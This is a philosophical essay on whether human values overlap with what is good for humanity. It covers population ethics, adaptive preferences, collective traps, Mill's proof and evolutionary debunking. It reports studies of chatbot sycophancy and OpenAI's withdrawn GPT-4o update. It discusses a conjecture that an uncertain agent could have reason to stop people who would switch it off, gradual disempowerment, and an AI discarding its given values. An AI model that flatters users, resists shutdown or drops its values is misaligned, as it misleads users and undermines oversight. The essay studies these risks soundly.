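Future people are a problem for the idea that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. Suppose we use up the world's resources, live well for a while, and leave our descendants much poorer. This policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children. Parfit argues that after three centuries, no one alive would have been born without it, so if their lives are worth living, it is not worse for any of them. He still concludes that the policy is bad. To explain why, we have to compare different groups of people who might exist.

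Comparing totals is the natural way to do this, but it leads to what Parfit calls the repugnant conclusion. However good a world is, a large enough population with lives barely worth living counts as better. Ten billion people with excellent lives, at a welfare level of 81 each, have a total of 810 billion. A trillion people at 1, with lives barely worth living, have a total of a trillion, so their world counts as better. Giving priority to the worse off by adding up square roots of welfare makes the problem worse. The excellent world then scores 90 billion, so 91 billion people at 1 are enough to outscore it.

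Average welfare avoids this result but has others that are at least as bad. Parfit describes one hell in which ten people suffer agony for fifty years and another in which ten million people suffer the same agony for one day less. He uses the case against choosing principles by self-interest, but it also counts against averages, since the second hell has the slightly better average. Averages can even favour creating misery over creating happiness, a result philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. If a hundred people live at a welfare level of 81, adding another hundred at 71 lowers the average to 76, while adding one tortured person at −100 lowers it only to about 79.

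A floor above 1 rules out the trillion drab lives. But if we strictly apply a floor of 9, a population of a hundred people at 9 is better than a population of ten billion people at 81 and one person at 8.

Nobody today can choose between ten billion excellent lives and a trillion drab ones. Parfit argues that the choice is still a fair test of a principle, because we can easily imagine it and only a lack of resources prevents us from making it. His argument is stronger for a standard meant to guide a very capable agent, which might have those resources.

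### Why no standard meets every demand

Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems that limit what any formula can do, including any cleverer one that someone may yet find. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) reports a simple theorem from the series. We can illustrate it by starting with ten billion people at 81 and changing the world in three steps.

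1. Raise the ten billion to 82 and add 990 billion people at 1. Everyone who already existed is better off and the new lives are worth living, so the world is no worse.
2. Put all trillion people at 2. The ten billion lose 80 each and the 990 billion gain 1 each. The total rises and the inequality disappears, so again the world is no worse.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is clearly better.

The last world is therefore better than the first, even though it contains a trillion people with lives barely worth living. But we wanted to say that some population with excellent lives, such as the one we started with, is at least as good as any such world, and we can't say this if we accept all three steps. If 990 billion small gains seem too few to justify the second step, we can add more people. The contradiction remains as long as some number would be enough.

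Some philosophers escape by accepting the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, makes this harder. He considers the very repugnant conclusion, on which ten billion excellent lives are worse than a billion lives of terrible suffering plus enough lives barely worth living. With the suffering lives at −100, a trillion lives at 1 are again enough to give the worse-looking world the higher total. Arrhenius proves that no ranking of populations meets all of five conditions:

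- If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.
- For some number of people, giving them all excellent lives instead of barely good ones makes up for a slight loss to one other person.
- It is no worse to lower one better-off person slightly if this raises enough worse-off people to her new level.
- Some number of very bad lives is so bad that adding any number of good lives instead would be no worse.
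- Whoever else exists, adding some population with excellent lives is no worse than adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

The theorem depends on these conditions, and not everyone accepts them. An essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering objects that most of Arrhenius's theorems assume gains to people who are already well off can make up for someone else's suffering. On the essay's view, no gain is large enough to justify such a trade. This view is consistent, but it means refusing excellent lives to billions of people if one person in pain would suffer slightly more as a result. It also doesn't answer the three-step argument, in which nobody's life is bad.

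Another proposed solution, one of many that *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) lists, is that some excellent lives are worth more than any number of drab ones. But a long series of small losses can turn an excellent life into a drab one, so anyone who holds this view must accept that at some point no number of drab lives could make up for one small loss.

The impossibility results depend on their exact conditions. Sakamoto (2023) shows that some rankings avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion while satisfying several standard requirements, but that defining what they must avoid more strictly can make this impossible. Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that on a broad enough definition every candidate ranking in population economics implies some repugnant conclusion. If so, having such an implication doesn't count against any one ranking more than the others.

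### Leaving the standard uncertain

Eckersley doubts that we should pick one condition to give up and build that choice into a machine. There is no political agreement on which condition it should be, and he thinks it would be irresponsible to act as if there were. Learning the standard from people's judgements doesn't solve the problem, because a complete ranking of outcomes learned this way would still violate one of the conditions. Eckersley points out that the theorems also apply to quality-adjusted life years, which Britain's National Health Service uses to measure benefits.

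He proposes that the objective itself should contain uncertainty, for example by leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked. In our example, the three steps and the judgement about excellent lives give four comparisons. At least two of them must stay open, because if we left open only whether the first world is at least as good as the last, the three steps would already imply that it isn't.

The other way is to give each comparison a probability. Any complete ranking of the four worlds gets at least one of the four comparisons wrong by our own judgment. The probabilities of getting each one wrong therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 25% or higher. With a cycle of n comparisons, at least one is 1/n or higher. A system could then choose the option most likely to be best if it is ahead by some margin, and otherwise ask a person.

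Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. This exception is large, because people who might switch an agent off threaten almost any objective it could have. An agent unsure which of ten standards is right could therefore still have reason to stop them. A better argument for uncertain objectives is that they honestly reflect what we don't know.

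People can often make a decision without choosing between rival standards of what is good for humanity. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* raises the possibility that, given the facts about the climate, all the rival standards support the same policy, in which case the paradoxes of population ethics would not affect that decision. The same seems true of antibiotics for colds, since giving them to everyone who asks lowers both total and average welfare, harms the worst off most and pushes some people below any reasonable minimum.

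We could therefore call a value human-friendly only if its pursuit would be good by every standard on a stated list. This makes the friendly region smaller and membership harder to prove, but critics who favour different standards on the list could all accept the proof. The method will not settle how many people should live a thousand years from now, because the standards conflict on that question. Anyone who claims that a target is good for humanity in such cases has to name the standard they are using and say which of the conditions that standard breaks. Limiting the agent to small decisions helps only a little, since small decisions can also break the conditions, and many of them together can have large effects.

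### A dilemma of definition

Suppose we define both human values and what is good for humanity as what people would want if they knew the facts, with different people's wants combined in the same way for both. Then human values are human-friendly by definition, and no discovery about people or the world could show otherwise. But this tells us very little. Someone who feared that well-informed people might want something terrible has no reason to fear it less, because we have only defined whatever they want as good.

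If human values are what people want today, and what is good for humanity depends on the informed wants of everyone who will ever live, the two can differ, as they do over antibiotics. But this only compares some wants with others, so a critic can still ask whether it would be good for people to get what they want.

Alternatively, we can define what is good for humanity without mentioning what people want, for example by happiness or by an objective list. The claim that human values and human-friendly values overlap could then be false. One way to rule that out is to say that anyone who knew all the relevant facts would want what is good for her. Parfit notes that a defender of an objective list can say this, but only by counting facts about what is good as relevant. If we include only facts that don't concern value, we have to allow for the mathematician who knows everything about her options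 and still wants to count grass. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, said that a person's good is what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason. But that also brings value back in, because some desires then count as unreasonable however well informed they are.

Perhaps nobody like the grass-counter or the undetected sadist has ever existed. Parfit thinks this wouldn't save a desire theory of welfare, because anyone who admits that such people's wishes could be bad for them has already given up the idea that wanting something makes it good. But someone who defines welfare independently of desire can admit this and still make the empirical claim, which needs evidence, that real people who know the facts nearly always want what is good for them.

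## Finding where the two come apart

People often want things that are bad for them or for others. They do so for several reasons, which need different remedies. A patient who wants antibiotics for a virus may stop wanting them once she learns that they don't work on viruses. But information wouldn't help a group of people who already know they would all be better off if everyone gave up a habit, because none of them gains by giving it up alone.

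Anyone who proposes a target can use the list below to check whether pursuing it would serve a want that shows one of these signs or overlook something nobody asks for.

| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | The want changes when people learn a fact |
| Weak self-control | People pay, or go to some trouble, to limit their own later choices |
| Adaptation to few options | People start to want more once they can get more |
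| Collective trap | People insist on taking part but would pay for everyone to stop |
| Narrow concern | Those who bear the cost had no say |
| Neglect | Something would do great good by the chosen standard, but hardly anyone asks for it |

Several of these signs show only that a person has two conflicting wants. We still need a theory of welfare to say which is better for her.

### Ignorance and weak self-control

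Ignorance is the easiest cause to check for, at least in principle, because we can tell someone the missing fact and see whether they still want the same thing. This test doesn't detect weak self-control, since a smoker can know the statistics about lung cancer and still want a cigarette. For that we have to look for other evidence, such as whether she gives the packet to a friend and asks him not to hand it back.

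In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song looked for this kind of behaviour among about 2,000 American adults. They recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. A randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit on the spot. The researchers also paid some participants, chosen in a separate random draw, $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

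Participants received nothing for setting limits, but 78% of those who could set them chose limits that constrained them, and kept them until the last weeks of the experiment. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks, which someone who simply enjoys scrolling would have no reason to do.

The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments ended, people still used the apps 19 minutes less a day for the first three weeks and 12 minutes less for the next three, which suggests that people scroll partly out of habit. People who received neither treatment also kept underestimating their future use, by about six minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their past use. From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that weak self-control accounts for 31% of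 use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate is larger than the drop in use the limits produced because, in their model, using the apps less today also makes people want to use them less tomorrow.

It is less clear that using the apps less made anyone's life better. Both treatments reduced reported symptoms of addiction, such as losing sleep to the phone. People who were paid also scored higher on an index of well-being, but the clear gains were in concentration and avoiding distraction. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance. So the experiment is strong evidence that people want to scroll and also want to scroll less, but weaker evidence that the wish to scroll less is the better guide to their welfare. Some may enjoy their evenings on YouTube and set limits only because they have learned to feel guilty. The participants had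 also chosen to join a study about screen time, at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys encouraged them to set limits that matched the use they had called ideal.

An AI that maximised time on the apps and an AI that enforced the limits would therefore both serve something the same people want. Anyone who counts only one of these desires as a human value has to explain why it represents the person better than the other.

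### Wants that shrink to fit

People who can't have something often stop wanting it. The political theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people adjust in this way without noticing. He distinguished them from wants that people deliberately train themselves to have, as a Stoic might.

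The economist Amartya Sen saw that this makes satisfaction a poor measure of how well people live. Someone who has been poor all her life may learn to take pleasure in very little, which makes her poverty look mild. Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only a few per cent of the widows did, and Sen saw no reason to think the widows were healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a village in southern India who did not complain about their lack of reliable clean water. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their conditions, they began to protest and demand better.

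Adaptation is hard to separate from ignorance in Nussbaum's case, because the programme also taught the women things they hadn't known. The clearest test would be to change only what people can get and see whether they want more. Even that is imperfect, since new options can create wants as well as restore them. For example, if a man first wants a sports car after a showroom opens on his street, the showroom probably created the wish rather than restoring one he had suppressed.

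Many people find this way of talking disrespectful. It lets outsiders, often richer ones, dismiss what a poor woman says about her own life on the ground that her circumstances have shaped her mind, even though circumstances have shaped the outsiders' minds too. The philosopher Uma Narayan discusses veiled women in a religious community in Old Delhi who complained about the heat of the veil and the limits on their schooling and movement, but also valued the standing that veiling gave them. Calling their preference a symptom would miss most of this, including that they knew what they were giving up and had struck the best bargain they could.

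The objection seems right about the veiled women but less damaging to Sen's survey. Illness can be measured without asking anyone how content she is, so a survey of contentment and a medical examination can disagree. A want that arose from deprivation isn't necessarily bad for the person who has it. Suppose a dancer loses the use of her legs and comes to love painting. Her new want is adaptive, but according to hedonism her life may be going very well, and on an objective-list theory it may contain as much achievement as before. But adaptation does show that people who ask for little may still need a lot. A system that learned only from requests would give a clinic to the village that asked for one and nothing to the village that had stopped asking, even if both had the same diseases.

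### Collective traps

Things can go badly even when everyone knows the facts, has perfect self-control and wants a reasonable amount. Suppose each of 100 people can join an activity that gives her a benefit of 1. Each person who joins does 0.02 of harm to each of the 100, including herself. Joining changes her own welfare by 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 whatever the others do, so she joins. When all 100 have joined, each gains 1 and loses 100 × 0.02 = 2, which leaves her at −1. If nobody had joined, everyone would be at 0.

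In general, if n people join, each of them ends up at 1 − 0.02n and everyone else at −0.02n. With up to 49 users, the users are glad the activity exists and only the others lose. At 50, users break even. From 51 on, every user would be better off if the activity had never existed, but each would still lose 0.98 by quitting alone. The total for the whole group is −n, so it falls with each new user, even while the users are glad the activity exists.

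Each person in this example ranks the outcome in which nobody joins above the one in which everybody does, so their value functions aren't bad. The divergence arises if we infer their values from their choices, because each person chooses taking the behaviour of the other 99 as given. An agent that gave each person what she asked for would leave everyone at −1, whereas an agent that used their value functions to compare whole outcomes would choose the one that leaves everyone at 0.

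In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested whether social media is such a trap. In 2023 they asked American college students who used TikTok or Instagram how much they would have to be paid to give up their accounts for four weeks. A computer would draw an offer, and only students whose price was below it could be paid, so asking for too much risked getting nothing. The researchers then asked each student how much she would need if all the participating students at her university had also been asked to quit for money. Finally, they asked how much she would need, or would pay, to have all the participating students' accounts deactivated, including her own.

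| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment they needed if others had been asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

When Bursztyn and colleagues asked active users why they stayed on the platforms, the most common reason was fear of missing out. Students valued navigation apps less when the question concerned everybody's access, but still valued them highly, so the social media result doesn't seem to come from a general dislike of technology companies or from how the researchers asked. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) add in their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, that the average payment to shut down TikTok rises from $24 to $43 when the sample includes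 students who don't use it.

The sample limits how far this generalises. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and people who most want to keep their accounts are probably less likely to agree. But even among the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Students were also unsure that a mass shutdown would happen. They put the chance at about 45% for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more for it.

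Economists call these sums measures of welfare, but the experiment measured only what students would pay. It did not check whether they were happier after a month without TikTok. It shows that many students want to be on TikTok as long as their friends are, but would prefer that nobody were. There is some reason to trust the second preference more, because it rests on comparing two outcomes for the whole group. However, Bursztyn and colleagues allow that the fear of missing out may rest partly on misperception. If a student who quit alone would miss very little, her problem would be ignorance, and she could quit without her friends.

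A company can also profit from deepening a trap, because it can raise demand for its product without improving it by making life worse for people who don't have it. Bursztyn and colleagues mention that iPhones display messages from other phones in green bubbles, which makes it obvious who doesn't own an iPhone. An AI system whose target was to satisfy as much demand as possible would have the same incentive.

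### Who is left out

The people in a trap at least bear the harm themselves, but often the harm falls on people who weren't asked. Suppose a policy would give each of the eight billion people now alive a benefit of 1 and take 1 from each of eighty billion people who will live later. The same people will live either way. If those alive now care only about themselves, they all want the policy, even though it would lower total welfare by 72 billion. They don't want it out of malice, which is a separate problem that matters most when we combine many people's values into one target.

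Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, has argued that this kind of narrowness will determine how obedient AIs are used. If engineers build AIs that do what people want, he expects the effect to be much like making people richer, and people spend most of their money on themselves, their families and their friends. In one breakdown of the typical American household's budget for 2019, only about 3% went to gifts and charity. The market won't supply selfless AIs either, since few employers would hire a worker who served humanity at large instead of them. Barnett concludes that an AI that serves people's wants is not a moral achievement in itself, though he grants that an AI with goals of its own might be worse.

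His main example is meat. Many people dislike the suffering of farm animals but buy the meat anyway, because giving it up would mean losing something they care about more. He imagines a similar choice about AIs. If machines that can suffer were more productive, people who wanted cheap goods might well accept the suffering.

An obvious reply is that selfish wants are limited. A person can eat only so many dinners, so very rich people might devote most of what they have to moral aims. Barnett answers that people today are far richer than their ancestors and don't clearly give away a larger share. He may be right, but he is extrapolating from household budgets to a level of wealth that has no precedent. The conflict could also disappear if somebody made meat without animals at the same price and with the same taste, because people could then eat what they like without going against their consciences.

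Household budgets show how far people's concern extends when they have to pay for it. They don't show that humanity is worse off, and Barnett himself points out that selfish spending often makes people happy. His example about animals also raises a problem of definition. If what is good for humanity includes only human welfare, eating meat might be a human-friendly value despite what it does to pigs. To object on the pigs' behalf, we have to include their welfare too. Someone who tests a target therefore needs to list everyone who counts, then check who on that list had no vote, had no money or didn't exist when people's wants were recorded.

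### Good things that hardly anyone wants

A value can also be human-friendly without being a human value. A new antibiotic does the most good if doctors hold it back until the older ones fail. But patients want it now, the company wants to sell it, and hardly anyone feels a desire to keep it in reserve. If we asked people directly, many would probably agree that it should be held back, so keeping it in reserve may be among their considered principles but not their felt desires.

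There are other goods that people don't ask for because each person would gain so little. If a small improvement to ventilation spared every person one day of illness in a lifetime, no one would campaign for it, but across eight billion people it would prevent about 22 million years of illness. We find such cases by adding up the effects on everyone, since looking at what people ask for won't reveal them.

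Bostrom's imagined superintelligence that serves humanity above all is a harder case, because few parents accept such complete impartiality even as a principle. Someone who had promised to find a target that is both human and human-friendly couldn't use it, however much good it might do.

Claims of this sort are open to abuse, since anyone who wants to overrule people can claim to know what is good for them. That person may be right under theories of welfare that don't depend on desire, but has to say which good they mean and how to measure it, as we can measure illness by counting days.

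### Chatbots that people prefer

Several of these causes can operate in one conversation. AI chatbots tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them more than they deserve. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

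They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. After eight exchanges, those whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves 25% more in the right, about one point on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the two experiments in which people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had read flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others. But people rated the flattering answers 9 to 15% better and said they were more likely to use the chatbot again.

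Ignorance plays a part here, since participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". So does narrow concern, because the other person in the quarrel is not in the conversation, and the flattering answers were less likely to mention that person's view. The user also presumably wants two things that conflict, to hear that she was right and to keep her friend.

However, Cheng and colleagues measured opinions, intentions and letters, so they didn't find out whether any friendship suffered. Some people in a quarrel are in the right and would do better not to apologise. The experiments also lacked a neutral chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism.

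A newer set of studies, reported by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot. In a test with 1,099 people, users who had a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's view less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Blaming someone isn't the same as refusing to apologise, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it suggests that criticism may account for some of that result.

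Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal problems with a chatbot about every other day. By the end, those given a flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with real people than those given a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups did not differ in mood or in time spent with other people. When another 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. Those who chose it said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

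Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to measuring how people fare when they get what they prefer. It found a small harm in how people felt about their relationships. A hedonist who looked only at mood would find no harm. The study also lasted only three weeks, which is a short time for a friendship to suffer.

Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports a software analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which looked for exchanges that might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements or take over decisions that depend on their values. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with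 a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

Regret is good evidence that a person's wants conflicted, but weaker evidence about her welfare, since people also regret things that did them good. Most of the conversations contained no sign of what happened later. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to let someone else decide. If so, deferring to a machine would itself be a human value, and we would still have to ask whether it was good for people.

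Developers train chatbots partly on users' approval, so the chatbots can learn to cater to these preferences. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admits that the new version had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had found the model slightly "off" before its release, but users in trials rated it well and OpenAI released it.

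The complaints that followed also came from users, so the episode shows that a rating given just after an answer can conflict with what users think once they have seen more of the same behaviour. A developer who had defined "what users want" by the ratings would have had no reason to withdraw the update. The episode doesn't show a conflict between human wants and human welfare, since the ratings and the complaints both reflected what users wanted, and nobody measured how people's lives went during those three days.

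### When every AI serves its user well

Correcting sycophancy would not remove every divergence, because each user could get excellent service while humanity as a whole still lost out. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. In their account, as AIs come to do these things better and more cheaply, they will replace people in one role after another, and people will gradually lose the means of steering society towards what they value, even if no AI rebels.

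The argument has a similar structure to the example of the hundred people. Suppose that each of them runs a business and gains 1 by replacing her staff with AIs, but each replacement reduces everyone's influence over how society works, a loss worth 0.02 to each of them. Each owner correctly expects her own replacement to leave her 0.98 better off, but when all hundred replace their staff, each ends up at −1. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this process could start before AIs work alone. Teams of people and AIs might outcompete people without AIs while producing work that no longer expresses what their human members care about.

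This is a forecast, and the 0.02 in the example is invented. If each replacement took less than 0.01 from everyone, the owners would gain by acting together as well as separately. Obedient AIs might also help their users to see the danger and agree on limits, which the hundred people in the example couldn't do. People might also lose influence without faring badly. If the machines went on looking after them, a hedonist might find nothing to regret, but someone who counts governing one's own life as a good would find a great loss. Kulveit and colleagues' worry is strongest if people who lose their influence later lose their welfare too, because nothing depends on them any more. Inspectors who tested each AI only against its own user's wishes would not notice, since every AI would pass.

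## Arguments that the two overlap at all

People can want many things that are bad for humanity and still want some that are good for it. Showing that they do requires an argument, even in the case of happiness, which nearly everyone wants and which seems obviously good. Studying people can show that they want happiness, but not that it is good. A sound argument from what people want to what is good would establish at least one thing that people want and that is good.

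### Mill's proof

The best-known attempt is in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1863). John Stuart Mill concedes there that nobody can prove an ultimate end in the ordinary sense of "prove", but thinks we can still give reasons for accepting one. His go roughly as follows:

1. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it.
2. In the same way, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.
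3. Each person desires her own happiness.
4. So each person's happiness is a good to that person.
5. So the general happiness is a good to all people taken together.

Mill then argues that people desire nothing except happiness for its own sake. A miser may love money for itself, but only because he has come to associate it with pleasure, so that having it is now part of his happiness. Mill needs this claim to show that happiness is the only good, but one good thing that people want would be enough to show that some human value is friendly. Some criticisms of Mill are therefore irrelevant here. For example, G. E. Moore, in the chapter on hedonism in *Principia Ethica* (1903), objects that someone who wants a glass of port must want the port as well as the pleasure, or else her desire might lead her to drink wormwood. Even if he is right, pleasure could still be one of the good things people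 want.

Moore's objection to the step from "desired" to "desirable" matters more. "Visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" has to mean worth desiring, just as "detestable" means what we ought to detest. People's desire for something proves that they can desire it, but not that they should, and some desires are bad. Moore thinks Mill has in effect defined "good" as "desired", so that saying happiness is good because people desire it only means that they desire it because they desire it. Moore calls defining "good" in terms of natural properties like this one the naturalistic fallacy.

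Arthur Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, holds that Moore's argument doesn't refute such definitions in general and only shows that some people who give them are inconsistent. Someone could consistently say that "good" means only "desired", but then human values are good by definition and, as we saw earlier, we learn very little from the overlap.

Mill's defenders reply that he never gave this definition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, he treats desire as evidence of what is desirable, because he thought all knowledge has to start from experience and that so-called moral intuitions mostly repeat what society has taught us. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility*, compares desiring something to seeing it as good. On this reading, a thing can look good to us without being good, just as a straight stick looks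 bent in water.

This makes the argument more reasonable but also weaker. If we doubt our eyes, we can touch the stick or measure it, but it is less clear how to check a desire. One obvious test is whether the desire survives learning more. The patient's wish for antibiotics disappears once she learns about viruses, whereas the wish to be happy survives almost anything we learn. That is a reason to trust the wish to be happy more, but it does not answer someone who doubts that desires are evidence of value at all.

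Scholars still disagree about what kind of argument this is. *Mill's proof* (2002) examines how we might read the argument as deductively valid. Elijah Millgram (2000), in *Mill's proof of the principle of utility*, considers it tight but deeply incoherent. Validity alone wouldn't help much, because we can make almost any argument valid by adding a premise. If the added premise is that whatever people desire for its own sake is good, Moore's question about bad desires becomes an objection to that premise.

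### From each person's happiness to everyone's

Critics say that Mill's step to the general happiness commits a fallacy of composition. *J. S. Mill's "proof" of the principle of utility* (R. F. Atkinson, 1957) describes this fallacy as an illicit move from a claim about each member of a collection to a claim about the whole. For example, each of a hundred people may fit into a lift, but it doesn't follow that all hundred fit together. Sayre-McCord quotes the philosopher F. H. Bradley's joke that Mill has shown either that everybody desires his own pleasure because everybody desires his own pleasure, which is trivial, or that everybody therefore desires everybody else's, which doesn't follow.

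According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill explained in a letter to Henry Jones that he meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, then the sum of these goods must be a good. Weight adds up in this way. If each of a hundred people weighs something, so do all of them together. Mill's step works if goodness adds up as weight does, but he needs a reason to think so. Even then, the sum ignores how the happiness is distributed, which matters to anyone who gives priority to the worse off.

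An egoist can also agree that her happiness is good for her and that Ben's is good for Ben, but deny that Ben's happiness is good in any sense that concerns her. Sayre-McCord thinks Mill assumes that people see happiness itself as good, not only the fact that it is theirs. Someone who wants a cake because it is delicious has to admit that it would be just as delicious if Ben ate it. If happiness is like that, anyone who values her own has to admit that Ben's is good too. But an egoist who values her happiness only because it is hers doesn't have to admit this. Even someone who accepts that Ben's happiness is as valuable as her own might hold, as C. D. Broad suggested, that her only direct duty is to produce her own.

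Even if the argument works, it shows only that the general happiness is good and that someone who wants to be happy wants a part of it. It doesn't give us a value function that is both human and human-friendly. An agent that cared only about Anna's happiness would carry out a plan that gave her 5 units of happiness and took 3 each from Ben and Clara, although this would lower the general happiness by 1. Anna's wish is human, but a capable agent that pursued nothing else would be dangerous to everyone except her. Pursuing the general happiness would be good by Mill's own standard, but he told Jones that he wasn't claiming that everybody wants it. To show that it is a human value, we would have to find people who do want it. Some utilitarians probably come close, but then the case for overlap depends on surveying utilitarians and accepting their standard, and Mill's proof is only a reason to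 accept that standard.

### What evolution does to the evidence

If desires are evidence of value, we can ask what made them reliable. Evolution partly explains why eyesight is reliable, since people who couldn't see dangers such as cliffs tended to leave fewer descendants. Evolution might seem to have made our desires reliable too, since natural selection made us want food, warmth, friends and healthy children, all of which are good for us.

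In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argues that evolution gives this sort of confidence no support if truths about value don't depend on anyone's attitudes. She asks how natural selection, which has strongly shaped what we value, is related to those truths. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched them. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If there is a relation, the obvious explanation is that our ancestors survived because they could tell what was truly good. Street thinks this is poor science. We have to mention cliffs to explain why it helped our ancestors to see them, but we can explain why ancestors who cared about their children left more descendants without mentioning whether caring for children is good.

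In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin thought that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. They would presumably be as sure that this was right as we are that it is wrong.

Michael Dale and Bradford Saad (2024) explain in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* how arguments like Street's undermine a belief. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have good reason to hold it. In the same way, a debunking argument takes away our reason for thinking that human values and human-friendly values overlap, but doesn't show that they fail to overlap.

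David Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) defends the view that value is independent of our attitudes, and argues that a "third factor" could explain a match between our values and what is good. Suppose that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed our ancestors to value what helped them survive. Our values would then tend to match what is good because both are connected to survival, even though neither caused the other.

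The objection is that Enoch assumes what is in question. We think survival is good, but evolution would have made us think so whether or not it was true. Darwin's bee-people could likewise argue that killing one's brothers is at least somewhat good, that selection pushed them to value it, and that their values are therefore reliable. Enoch's defenders can answer that every explanation has to start somewhere, and that we also rely on our eyes when we study how eyesight works. But studying eyesight can reveal our eyes' faults, as it did with optical illusions and colour blindness. It is hard to see how a species that valued survival could fail a test that starts by assuming that survival is good.

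So Enoch shows that someone who already accepts the value of survival needn't believe in a coincidence, but he doesn't give a doubter a reason to accept it. Even if survival is good, that gives us little reason to think that human values are good for humanity as a whole. Selection also favoured people who took food from strangers to feed their own children. Doing this helps some people survive at the expense of others, so the desire to do it isn't human-friendly just because survival is good.

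Street's own solution is to give up the idea that value is independent of our attitudes. On her view, as Dale and Saad summarise it, moral facts are what a certain procedure would construct from the moral stances that people actually hold. It is then unsurprising that our values match the truth about value, because that truth depends on our attitudes. But we learn hardly more from this overlap than we would if "good" simply meant "desired". It may not even be the overlap we were looking for, because Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula who wanted above all to torture people would have reason to do it. His values would match what is valuable from his own standpoint without being good for humanity.

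Street's view also doesn't protect every moral belief from evolutionary discoveries. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If the procedure would drop this belief once people knew how it evolved, the belief is false on a view like Street's.

### An AI that accepts a debunking argument

Dale and Saad point out that even if developers found a target in the overlap and gave it to an AI, the AI might not keep it. It could learn that natural selection shaped human values, conclude that the values it got from people are unjustified, and adopt others. An unsound argument could have this effect if the AI found it convincing.

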